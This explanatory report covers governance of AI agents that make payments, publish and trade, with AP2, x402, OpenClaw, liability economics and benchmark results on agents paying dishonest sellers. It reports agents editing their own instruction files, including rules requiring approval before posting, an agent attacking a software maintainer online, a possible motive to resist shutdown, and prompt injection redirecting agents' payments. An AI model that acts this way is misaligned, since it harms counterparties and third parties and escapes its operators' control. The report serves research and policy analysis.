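# Governing AI agents that pay, publish and trade in live environments

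## How AI agents come to pay, publish and trade

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a wallet. It writes a request to use one, an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Most agents also have a memory, usually files that the program loads into the model's input when a session starts. Many run on a schedule, so they start work without anyone typing a message. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) traces the particular risks of agents to their ability to act in pursuit of goals, which models that mainly produce content lack.

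Some AI agents now act in live environments, meaning real payment systems, public platforms and markets, where their actions affect people who never agreed to take part in a test. Several parties can be involved. The user is the person or firm the agent acts for. The operator configures and runs the agent, and is usually also the user when the agent runs on a home computer. The provider supplies the underlying model or the finished agent product. The platform is the website, network or exchange where the agent acts. The counterparty is the other side of a payment, sale or trade, and a third party is anyone else the action affects, such as a person the agent writes a post about.

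Financial agents involve additional firms, including the company that operates the agent's wallet, and each participant may in turn depend on outside data, cloud services or other agents (Gong, 2026, *Agent-to-Agent Finance*). In this account, the legal principal is still a human or an institution, but it is difficult to show that every step along the chain stayed within what that principal wanted.

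### A purchase with a signed mandate

Online payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. In September 2025, Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, for purchases made by AI agents. More than 60 firms backed the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2's documentation states that, without the protocol, a merchant or bank cannot establish whether the user authorized such an order, whether it reflects what the user wanted, or who is accountable if it is wrong.

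The protocol relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to do. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds. The merchant receives a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and the firms that move the money receive a Payment Mandate, which covers the payment.

Worldline, a European payments company, gives the example of a customer who wants a limited-edition pair of sneakers the moment they go on sale next Tuesday, provided they cost less than €250. The customer will not be at the screen. Under the current version of AP2, the purchase would run like this:

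1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which contain limits (these sneakers, this shop, under €250) instead of a finished order. They include the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary deterministic code with no language model in it, displays the limits. The customer signs.
3. On Tuesday the agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed statement of its contents and price.
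4. The agent writes "closed" mandates for that exact basket and signs them with its own key. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document, ties them to the merchant's statement.
5. The credential provider, which holds the customer's payment details, compares the closed Payment Mandate with the limits the customer signed. The card network may do the same. If they match, the provider releases a payment credential.
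6. The merchant compares the basket with the signed limits, and the merchant's payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this basket. The payment goes through, and the merchant and the processor each issue a receipt.

A customer who is present skips the open mandates and signs the finished basket directly.

The customer can refuse at step 2, the credential provider or the network at step 5, and the merchant or its processor at step 6. A firm that refuses must return a receipt with the reason. AP2 has no procedure for reversing a transaction after settlement, when the payment is complete between the parties' accounts. The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves the dispute process to others.

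These checks test whether a purchase fits the signed limits, but not whether the limits match what the customer meant. The shopping agent drafts the limits, and AP2 doesn't specify how it should work out what the customer wants. If a customer asks for one particular model and the agent writes "sneakers under €250", the wrong pair will pass every later check. The main safeguard is the customer's careful reading of the screen at step 2.

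The rule against buying twice has a similar weakness. An agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, since otherwise it could approve several baskets with one signature. AP2 makes the shopping agent responsible for following this rule, though it also treats that agent as a potential attacker. A prudent credential provider would presumably keep its own record of used mandates.

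### A purchase over x402

Cards are better suited to buying sneakers than to paying for a single database query. The crypto exchange Coinbase created x402, an open protocol for very small purchases between programs. It is named after 402 "Payment Required", a long-unused status code in HTTP, the system browsers and servers use to exchange pages.

Suppose an agent needs one weather report from a server that charges $0.001, the example price in x402's *Exact*. As Coinbase describes it, the agent's software requests the data, and the server replies with code 402, a price, a payment address and the forms of payment it accepts. The agent's wallet signs a payment authorisation, and the software resends the request with the authorisation attached.

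The money is usually USDC, a stablecoin (a crypto token designed to keep the value of a currency) tied to the US dollar. Payments are usually authorised in a format that *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020) proposed for Ethereum and similar blockchains. Each authorisation has six fields: the payer's address, the payee's address, the amount, the earliest and latest times it is valid, and a random number (the nonce) that works only once.

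The server passes the signed authorisation to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf. The facilitator verifies it, and the server prepares the weather report. The facilitator then submits the authorisation to the blockchain, where the USDC contract moves the money, and the server delivers the report. Cloudflare, which supports x402 on its network, notes that the facilitator never holds the funds. The facilitator also can't redirect them, because any change to the authorisation would invalidate the signature. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the facilitator pays the blockchain's transaction fee, known as gas, so the agent doesn't need a second currency for fees.

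Settlement takes about a second, though some facilitators settle purchases in batches. Circle, which issues USDC, runs one service that settles each payment individually and another that collects signed authorisations and settles them together. Batching makes payments below a cent worth processing.

A payment can fail at several points before settlement. The wallet may refuse to sign if the operator has set limits on it. x402's *Exact Scheme* lists seven checks for the signed payment: the signature, the payer's balance, the amount, the time window, the nonce, the token and blockchain, and a trial run of the transfer. A payment may also fail if screening for suspicious funds flags the payer's address. Kim and colleagues included an optional function for cancelling an unused authorisation, but there is little time to use it. The sample authorisation in x402's specification is valid for 65 seconds,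 and the facilitator may settle the payment well before then.

x402's *FAQ* describes a payment as "irreversible once executed", so a buyer who wants the money back depends on the seller to send a new transfer. In Coinbase's sequence, settlement comes before delivery, so the agent pays before it can inspect what it bought.

The x402 authorisation also proves much less than an AP2 mandate. None of its six fields describes the goods, and none of the seven checks verifies that a user approved the purchase. The signature shows that whoever controls the wallet's key agreed to pay this sum to this address. Agents normally sign through a programmatic wallet, which software can operate without a person confirming each payment. Without further controls, such an agent can lose up to the full amount the operator has put in the wallet.

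### Agents that publish

An agent needs less infrastructure to publish than to pay. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in late January 2026, is self-hosted. The operator installs it on a personal computer or rented server and connects it to a provider's language model. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents* by Bau Lab, a research group that runs several of these agents, a single command is enough to start one on a rented virtual machine.

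The agent gets its accounts from the operator. OpenClaw comes with connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord and other messaging services, and it keeps the credentials for them in a folder on the machine it runs on. An operator can also hand over a username and password, as some bank customers have done over their banks' objections, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. The agent works from its own folder, the workspace, but OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* warns that this is "not a hard sandbox". Unless the operator turns on sandboxing, the agent's tools can reach files elsewhere on the machine.

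To publish something, the model writes the text and calls a tool, and the program sends the text from whichever account the operator has connected. A person doesn't have to start the process. By default, a "heartbeat" prompts the agent every 30 minutes to look for things to do, and a separate scheduler starts jobs at exact times. The default instructions, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, put emails, tweets and public posts under "Ask first". But they also let the agent commit and push its own changes to a code repository without asking, which publishes the changes if the repository is public. Because these rules are only sentences in a text file, they influence what the model does but can't block an action. Blocking one would require a separate control in the program.

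The agent can also rewrite its own instructions. At the start of every session, OpenClaw loads AGENTS.md, which contains the operating rules, and SOUL.md, which describes a persona and its boundaries. Both are plain text files in the workspace that the agent can change with its ordinary file tools, and the developers encourage it to do so. Under the default instructions, the agent should update AGENTS.md or another file when it learns a lesson, and OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* closes with the line "This file is yours to evolve." Edits to either file carry over into later sessions, so the agent could in principle change the rule about asking before posting. The template includes a request that the agent tell the user about any change to SOUL.md, but the agent can edit that request too.

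By default, OpenClaw cuts off an instruction file at 20,000 characters when loading it, so if an agent keeps adding lessons to the file, some of the text will eventually stop reaching the model.

Outsiders can exploit this arrangement through prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it in order to make the agent act against its user's wishes. OpenClaw's developers advise operators to treat incoming messages as untrusted, and by default the program requires approval of unknown senders on channels that accept direct messages. This approval doesn't cover the web pages and documents that the agent reads as it works. If text from one of these leads the agent to change its instruction file, the effect will last beyond that session.

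### From a model's output to an order

A trading agent needs an extra step to turn the model's judgement into an order. The program feeds the model prices, news and current holdings, and the model returns a signal, such as a judgement that a share looks cheap. The model or the code around it then has to specify what to trade, whether to buy or sell, how much, and usually the worst acceptable price, in a format that a broker's or exchange's software accepts. The code compares the order with any limits the operator has set and sends it. Gong draws the important line between the signal and the instruction that acts on it. A mistaken signal does not by itself transfer assets, whereas a payment instruction or a signed blockchain transaction changes people's rights and obligations.

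On a conventional exchange, an order becomes a trade when the exchange matches it with another order. Clearing then establishes what each side owes, and settlement moves the money and the securities. The broker can reject the order before it reaches the exchange, the exchange can reject it on arrival, and the agent can cancel any unmatched part.

In this system, software must trade through an account that a person or firm has opened after identity checks, and someone must be answerable for that account. Decentralised finance, a set of trading and lending programs that run on public blockchains, requires only a funded wallet. The agent signs a transaction, and the exchange program executes it if the conditions are met. Gong therefore expects agents to experiment with trading in decentralised finance first, but does not suggest that it is safer.

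### How widely people use these agents

The best counts come from public blockchains, because anyone can read them. Ling and colleagues found 136.7 million x402 settlements on Base, the main blockchain for such payments, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. The settlements totalled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each, and the researchers doubt that most of them reflect real demand. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 agents registered by 13 May 2026 in ERC-8004, a public registry on three blockchains where agents advertise their services. Only roughly 12,000 of them, between 3% and 15% depending on the blockchain, had both a valid registration file and a working contact address. Trading applications dominate on BNB Smart Chain, which had the most registrations.

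Figures for the other channels are weaker. OpenClaw had 373,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2026, according to Agentic AI's *OpenClaw*, an unofficial guide, but a star is closer to a bookmark than to an installation. For regulated finance, Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 75% of UK financial firms already used AI. About 55% of the uses they reported involved some automated decision-making, and few were fully autonomous. The survey covers every kind of AI, so it gives at most a loose upper limit on the use of trading agents in 2024.

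### What can be undone

Kolt lists functions that researchers want from the infrastructure around agents, including the ability to reverse some of the agents' actions. How far this is already possible depends heavily on the channel.

Card payments are the easiest to reverse. The customer disputes the charge, and the card system can take the money back from the merchant, which is called a chargeback. Eco, a stablecoin company, puts the chargeback window at 60 to 180 days. Spark's *Dispute Resolution Without Chargebacks* cites a Mastercard figure of 261 million disputes worldwide in 2025. A signed mandate may make some disputes harder for the customer to win, because the merchant can show that the purchase fell within limits the customer approved.

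A payer who wants to reverse an on-chain transfer has no bank to appeal to. x402 and MPP, another protocol for machine payments, both leave refunds to the seller. MPP's *Refunds* explains that the server sends the money back directly. This works when the seller is honest and can be found. In 2025, Circle released a Refund Protocol that adds a dispute window to USDC payments, and x402's developers mention escrow, which holds the money until some condition is met, as a possible addition. Both have to be in place before the payment, so neither helps an agent that has already sent an ordinary transfer to the wrong address.

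The operator or the platform can delete a post within seconds of noticing it, but copies, screenshots and search results may survive, and readers may still believe what they read. Code pushed to a public repository stays in every copy that others have downloaded. The person with the most reason to want published text removed is often a third party, who has no transaction to dispute and no access to the agent's account.

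A filled trade normally stands. Exchanges can cancel trades at plainly mistaken prices, but not trades that were merely foolish. The agent can still trade in the opposite direction at the current price. If it bought at $100 by mistake and sells at $97, it is back to its old position and has lost $3 a share. Other traders may also have changed their orders in response to the first purchase, and selling the shares does not reverse any trades they made as a result.

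## Why harm can be delayed or spread thin, and who is left with it: the theory

A chargeback, refund or correction helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time and thinks it worth pursuing. Long before AI agents existed, economists and lawyers studied what happens when nobody does. Delayed and diffuse harms are particularly hard to remedy this way. Delayed harm occurs, or comes to light, well after the action that caused it. Diffuse harm falls on so many people, or has so many contributors, that no single loss or cause stands out.

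### Delegating to something that cannot be paid or punished

Anyone who delegates a task takes on what economists call a principal-agent problem. The agent (a lawyer or an employee, say) may not do what the principal (the client or employer) wants, and the principal can't watch closely enough to be sure without losing the benefit of delegating. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this theory to AI agents, along with the common law of agency, the judge-made rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. Those rules don't cover AI agents directly, because only people and recognised bodies such as companies can be agents in law, but Kolt uses them as a guide to what can go wrong.

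One of his examples is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user knows little about the agent's abilities beforehand and may not be able to tell afterwards how it made the money. Developers don't help much with this. In an index of 67 AI agents that Kolt and colleagues compiled, fewer than 20% of developers disclosed a formal safety policy. The instruction also leaves open which platform, which customers and which sales tactics the agent may use. The agent might favour the company that built it, or hand parts of the job to other agents, which a human agent can normally do only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. Because profit is much easier to measure than decent treatment of customers, the agent may treat customers badly to make it.

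Principals usually control their agents with pay, penalties and monitoring. Pay and penalties rely on self-interest, which an AI agent may not have. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that robots "don't necessarily care about money". A developer could make an agent care by giving it resources of its own to protect, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. An agent that valued its own freedom could be deterred by the threat of losing it, but would also have a motive to resist shutdown. Kolt also thinks that incentives often address the wrong fault. A bonus motivates someone who could do the job properly but would rather not, whereas an AI agent often fails because it can't do the job.

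The principal-agent account is also limited because it mostly concerns the principal's own losses. An agent can serve its user perfectly and still mislead the buyers it deals with. Kolt warns that aligning one agent with one user does not account for the harm to everyone else. Since nobody can usefully pay or fine the agent, the incentive to protect others has to fall on the people and firms behind it. Six mechanisms can weaken that incentive or let the harm build up before anyone acts on it.

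### Harm that surfaces late

The simplest mechanism is late discovery. People use agents so that they don't have to review every action. A single wrong action looks ordinary, the agent repeats it, and the loss grows until someone checks the total. A hypothetical agent that makes 400 purchases a day and overpays by $2 each time would lose $24,000 in a 30-day month. A clerk who overpays by the same amount on 20 purchases a day would lose $1,200.

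More human review helps only up to a point. Kolt cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of asking people to supervise systems built to outperform them. Other AI agents could monitor these systems fast enough, but they may have the same faults as the agents they check, and people who trust them may check less often themselves. Delay can also remove a remedy, as when a cardholder finds an overcharge after a year and has probably missed the chargeback window.

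Published text can do harm long after it is posted because copies of it persist. Suppose an agent posts a false claim about someone and the operator deletes it the next day. By then another website has quoted it, and a second agent has saved it in its memory files and will use it in later answers. A reader who finds the claim in three places may take it as confirmed, although all three copies came from the same post. The damage may come years later, when an employer or landlord looks the person up. The person may never learn where all the copies are. That could happen to the volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib, whom an agent attacked in a blog post.

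### Losses too small or too scattered to pursue

A sensible person makes a claim only if the amount they are likely to recover is worth the time and money that claiming takes. A loss of a few dollars usually isn't worth claiming, so a large loss spread across many people can produce very few claims.

In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked a court to stop a payment card scheme. According to the FTC's *Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010), the organisers had put more than $10 million in unauthorised charges on over 1.3 million cards since at least 2006. They charged each card between 20 cents and $10, generally only once, through more than a hundred fake companies. The FTC still didn't know who they were. IEEE Spectrum's *Stealing Millions 25 Cents at a Time* gives slightly different totals of about 1.35 million charges worth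 $9.5 million, and reports that cardholders disputed 78,724 of them, or just under 6%. The scheme was deliberate fraud and involved no AI agents, but it combined small losses, late discovery and anonymous operators, and it continued for about four years despite tens of thousands of disputes.

The victims can't easily protect themselves in advance either. *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance* explains that negotiating contracts between a polluter and many scattered potential victims may cost too much. A shopping agent's future counterparties are in a similar position, since most of them don't know they will ever deal with it.

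Harm can also have too many contributors, which legal scholars call the "many hands problem". A purchase may go wrong because the model misread a page, a software tool returned an old price, the operator set a loose spending limit and the user gave a vague instruction. Each party can say that one of the others should have prevented it, or blame the agent's autonomy. Kolt cites a suggestion by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues that companies may arrange their supply chains this way on purpose. Agency law ties liability to control, so if courts applied it naively, an operator might reduce its liability by supervising its agent less.

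The contributors to a harm need not be connected to each other. For example, 10,000 unrelated agents might each post one slightly misleading review of the same restaurant, which loses its customers as a result. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action, and for each of the 10,000 operators the answer is yes.

Small errors can also add up in a more surprising way, when agents' actions are correlated. In another invented example, 1,000 trading agents each have a 1% chance on any day of wrongly deciding to sell. If their errors are independent, about ten of them sell on a typical day, and other traders hardly notice. If all the agents use the same model and react identically, the average is still ten sellers a day, but nobody sells on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day all 1,000 need buyers at once.

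Most real cases would lie somewhere in between. If each agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, then the average error of *n* agents has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

Adding agents shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change ρ. The average error of 100 agents is typically a tenth the size of a single agent's error if their errors are independent, but 71% of the size if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

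An operator who tests one agent alone won't find this harm, because it depends on what everyone else's agents are doing. It won't show up in the operator's accounts either, since they include the operator's own trading loss but not the losses of other people who had to sell at the lower price. Kolt describes a related danger, in which agents rely on each other and a failure in one spreads to the rest. The theory doesn't give the value of ρ for real trading agents, though researchers have looked for herding in simulated markets.

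### What an operator expects to pay

Liability is the usual way to make harm expensive for whoever could have prevented it. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) starts with a risk-neutral party, which cares only about the average outcome and so treats a 10% chance of having to pay $100,000 the same as a guaranteed bill for $10,000.

In his basic example, an accident causes a loss of 100. With no precautions, it has a 15% chance of happening. Moderate precautions cost 3 and lower the chance to 10%, and high precautions cost 6 and lower it to 8%. Adding the cost of precautions to the expected loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so moderate precautions are best for society. Without liability, the injurer would take no precautions. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm however careful it was, so its expected costs match these totals and it chooses moderate precautions.

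This works only if victims find the injurer. If they trace only a share *p* of harms to their source, an operator whose agent causes harm *H* expects to pay only *p* × *H*. To restore the full incentive, the court has to award *H*/*p* in the cases it sees, because *p* × *H*/*p* = *H*. If victims trace one case in ten, damages must be ten times the harm. On this reasoning, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award more than the harm if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

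In an invented example, a shop's agent overcharges 200,000 buyers by $3 each for delivery, a total of $600,000. The extra money goes to the delivery company, so the operator gains nothing from the mistake. A checking system that would prevent it costs $100,000, much less than the buyers lose, so society should want the operator to buy the system. But only one such case in ten is traced to its operator, so the operator's expected liability is $60,000. It saves $40,000 on average by not buying the system.

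With a tenfold multiplier, an operator who is caught owes $6 million. The expected payment rises to $600,000, so the checking system becomes the cheaper choice.

The result depends on who ends up with the money. If the operator had kept the $600,000, the tenfold award would only cancel its expected gain, and it would still have a reason not to spend $100,000 on the checking system. The award would have to exceed $7 million to change the operator's decision.

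Courts don't generally apply this rule to careless mistakes. Calandrillo (2012) criticises American tort law for requiring intentional or morally reprehensible conduct before a court can award punitive damages, a requirement he thinks deterrence doesn't justify. *Deterrence and Damages* argues instead that the multiplier is "almost never necessary" because other remedies, often much smaller ones, can deter equally well. This could be true of the invented shop, because its operator only has to decide whether to buy the checking system, and any award above $1 million would be enough to make it do so. But a court would need to know what prevention costs to set that lower figure. Both approaches also require an estimate of *p*, which is difficult to make because courts never see the cases that nobody traced.

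### Operators nobody can find, or who cannot pay

*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. A "disappearing defendant" escapes because nobody finds it, while a judgment-proof defendant escapes because it can't pay. The multiplier addresses the disappearing defendant, but only if victims sometimes find operators of that kind. If an operator is certain to stay anonymous, *p* is zero and no multiplier is large enough.

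An agent that runs on a schedule and pays from its own wallet could also continue for some time after its operator has forgotten about it. Kolt quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who fears that agents nobody can identify or switch off may become "space junk", like abandoned satellites that collide with working ones.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis of injurers who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. A person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because the rest is uncollectable. Such people take too few precautions and engage in too many risky activities. The effect on precautions is milder under a negligence rule, which makes injurers pay only if they took less than proper care. They then have more reason to be careful, because proper care frees them from liability completely.

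Suppose the operator in the delivery example owns $50,000. A court can order it to pay $6 million, but it can lose at most $50,000, and with a one-in-ten chance of being traced, its expected payment is $5,000. Tracing every case would raise this only to $50,000, still half the price of the checking system. This operator couldn't afford the system, so the best outcome would probably be that it didn't run the agent, but liability gives it little reason not to.

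Richer operators can be judgment-proof too. When victims trace one case in ten, an operator needs $1 million in assets for its expected payment to reach $100,000. An operator worth $600,000 could repay every buyer in full, but it can expect to pay at most $60,000, so it won't buy the checking system however large the award. A low chance of detection therefore makes the judgment-proof problem worse, because fewer operators have enough to pay the multiplied award.

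Voluntary insurance is unlikely to close the gap. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. Shavell considers several remedies, all with drawbacks. Compulsory insurance works well if insurers can observe people's precautions and set premiums accordingly, but otherwise it may make people less careful, because they no longer risk their own assets. Extending liability to a richer party helps if that party can control the injurer. A minimum asset requirement keeps out people who could cause losses they can't pay for, but it may also undesirably exclude some people with few assets (Shavell, 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*).

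The alternative to liability is to regulate conduct before harm occurs. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they would face a suit, and what each system costs to administer. Small or anonymous operators of AI agents may be unable to pay or may never be sued, which favours regulation. Knowledge of the risk may favour liability, because a regulator could easily know less about agents than the firms that build and run them.

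### Who bears each kind of loss

A user who bears a loss can change the agent's limits or stop using the agent. If the loss falls on a counterparty or a third party, the operator may never hear about it. The table shows where common losses start and who is likely to be left with them.

| Kind of loss | Who bears it first | What could move it to someone else | Who is probably left with it |
|---|---|---|---|
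| Unwanted purchase by card | User | A successful chargeback | Merchant if the dispute succeeds, otherwise the user |
| Mistaken stablecoin transfer | User or operator who funded the wallet | A voluntary refund, or escrow set up beforehand | User or operator |
| Bad trade | Owner of the trading account | A claim against the operator or provider | Owner of the account |
| Small overcharges to many buyers | Buyers | Mass disputes, a group lawsuit or a regulator | Mostly the buyers |
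| False post about a person | The person it describes | A claim against an operator the person can identify | The person it describes |
| Price fall after many agents sell together | Everyone who has to sell at the lower price | Very little, since no single order caused it | The same sellers |
| Any harm by an anonymous or judgment-proof operator | The victim | The victim's own insurance, or the liability of a richer party | The victim or an insurer |

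### Whether agents differ from ordinary software and firms

A sceptic could reply that little of this is new. Billing software can overcharge thousands of people, and firms can go bankrupt owing money to people they have harmed. The law deters companies, which can't feel shame or go to prison, by taking their money and punishing their managers. Employers answer for many of their employees' wrongs. US consumer law can treat a small harm to many people as a substantial injury, so in the card case the FTC acted for the victims and obtained a court order freezing the defendants' assets. Kolt himself says that AI agents are not arriving in a "legal vacuum".

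Agents may even be easier to police than people. Researchers can experiment on an agent in ways they couldn't on an employee, and a program can record everything an agent does. If victims and courts could see those records, *p* would rise.

This is a good reply, and it means that anyone arguing for special rules has to identify something in the theory that agents change greatly. One candidate is the size of the operator's assets relative to the harm. The organisers of the card scheme needed at least 14 recruits and 16 front companies to collect their money. If one person with a rented server can now cause losses on that scale, each operator can do more harm but may have very little money to pay for it. The chance of tracing a case could also fall if many people run agents from wallets and accounts that don't lead back to a name. Logs won't prevent this if only the operator holds them.

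AI agents' mistakes might also be more correlated than people's, and harder to foresee. Copies of ordinary software share bugs too, but human buyers, writers and traders make a wide variety of mistakes, and some of that variety would disappear if a few models took over their decisions. Negligence law generally covers only harms that someone could have foreseen. Kolt doubts that this requirement suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict, since an operator could use the unpredictability as a defence.

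The sceptic's case is strongest for a large company that sells a shopping agent under its own name, because victims can find the company, it can pay them, and a regulator can order it to refund small overcharges. The case is much weaker for an unnamed person whose self-hosted agent has a crypto wallet and a few social media accounts.

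## Controlled tests and small trials of agents that spend money

How much this matters depends on how often agents lose money, which can't be worked out from theory. Experimenters can measure it by giving an agent a budget and checking its purchases against its instructions. These experiments range from short tasks with a fraction of a cent at stake to a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease.

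### Paying dishonest sellers

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 AI models a crypto wallet and asked them to buy financial data. Each model attempted 80 payment tasks and 76 research questions once, for 1,872 runs in total. The agents spent real money, paying in USDC over x402 on a public blockchain, although many purchases cost a cent or less.

In a payment task, a client sets a budget, asks for a result such as the combined market value of two companies, and requires an expense report. The agent decides which simulated sellers to use and what to check before paying. In 26 of the tasks, the main difficulty is that some sellers are dishonest. They may ask the agent to pay again for data it has already bought, quote more than their listed price, or deliver the wrong item. The other 54 tasks mostly test calculation, accounting and staying within a budget.

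Ordinary code grades the agents by comparing the payments settled on the blockchain with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the expense report, so an agent can't pass by misreporting what it spent.

The models passed 90% of their runs on the calculation and budget tasks but only 66% on the adversarial ones. Sellers tried to charge twice for the same data 108 times, and the agents paid in 52 of those cases. The agents also agreed to pay more than the listed price in 60 of 343 cases. A "money error" in the table below means at least one payment or budget error in a task.

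| Model | Payment tasks passed (of 80) | Adversarial tasks passed (of 26) | Tasks with a money error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 20 | 4 |
| Beam 1.0 | 61 | 16 | 10 |
| GLM 5.3 | 60 | 12 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 7 | 12 |
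| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 56 | 12 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 2 | 26 |

Five of the models never paid twice. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company, paid all nine. The sample is small, but it suggests that copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake, which is the correlation that worried the theorists. A seller who knew which buyers used a model that pays twice could overcharge all of them, each by a sum too small to pursue. Sonnet also passed every budget task, so general competence did not prevent the mistake.

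An agent can fail a task while losing very little money. In one published example, both Claude models had spent $0.012 when a seller demanded another $0.001 for a document. Sonnet paid, finished at $0.013 and failed. Opus bought the document from a different seller for $0.010, finished at $0.022 and passed, so the correct decision cost the client $0.009 more. Failing the cheaper run makes sense if the aim is to find agents that a dishonest seller could exploit repeatedly, but it makes the failure rate a poor measure of the amount lost.

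The benchmark's measure of waste is easy to misread for a similar reason. It combines *r*<sub>P</sub>, the share of payment-task costs that went on failed tasks, with *r*<sub>R</sub>, the share of research costs that corresponds to marks the answers missed:

waste per $100 = 50 × *r*<sub>P</sub> + 50 × *r*<sub>R</sub>.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the lowest waste, with shares of 2.7% and 39.2%, or about $21 per $100. GPT-6 Luna had the highest, at about $71. These costs include the fee for running the model, which made up 99.7% of Fable's research spending. Nearly all of Fable's $21 therefore went to running an expensive model that wrote imperfect answers, and none of it came from payment or budget errors.

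With only one run per task, a score of 79 out of 80 has a 95% interval of 93% to 100%, so even the best models could have a true failure rate of several percent. BlockRun, the company that developed the benchmark, also has a conflict of interest because it operates the gateway through which all the models ran.

Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and prices before every payment. Duplicate payments or payments above the list price were the primary failure in 110 of the 175 failed payment runs. Ordinary code in the wallet could catch both without relying on the model.

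### Choosing between sellers

An agent can also waste money in an honest market by choosing badly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language models act for both buyers and sellers. The larger version has 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent can search, message businesses and pay, and each business's agent answers questions and sends priced proposals.

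The researchers scored each purchase as *U* = *V* × *F* − *P*. *P* is the price, *V* is twice the average price of the items, and *F* is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. If a dish costs $11 on average, *V* is $22. If the customer also asked for live music, buying the dish for $10 scores 12 at a restaurant that has music and −10 at one that doesn't.

When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, and longer lists of results made their choices even worse. In the restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 lowered the customers' total score by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

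Part of the reason may be that the agents rarely waited to compare offers. In tests with three proposals, they chose the first to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4.1, the least biased, chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. The agents had instructions to find the lowest price among suitable businesses, which they couldn't do after looking at only one proposal. Bansal and colleagues suspect that an agent with a longer list contacts more unsuitable businesses, and is then more likely to get a bad proposal first.

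If all the proposals are equally good, the customer loses nothing by taking the first. When they differ, both the customer and the better business that answered a little later lose out. The owner of that business would see orders fall and have no way to find out why. Few other experiments with spending agents can show this kind of harm, because few include competing sellers who can lose customers.

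The researchers also let some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injection in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the ordinary sales tricks, but under the strongest prompt injection the dishonest restaurant received an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments. Prompt injection often redirected every payment by GPT-4o and two small open models to the dishonest business.

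Newer models have superseded all of these, so the percentages describe agents as they were in 2025. The results from Agent Money Benchmark suggest that the best current models handle dishonest sellers much better. They provide little evidence about the first-offer bias, which Chen and colleagues did not measure. The marketplace's code is open source, so testing current models for this bias would be fairly easy.

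### Misleading an agent that uses a payment protocol

A signed mandate offers limited protection against a dishonest seller, because the agent chooses what to buy before the mandate is signed. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), by Debi and colleagues, made this point with the first published prompt-injection attacks on AP2. Its red-team test, in which researchers played the attacker, was very small, with ten trials of a single shopping task on one model. It did not test any defence.

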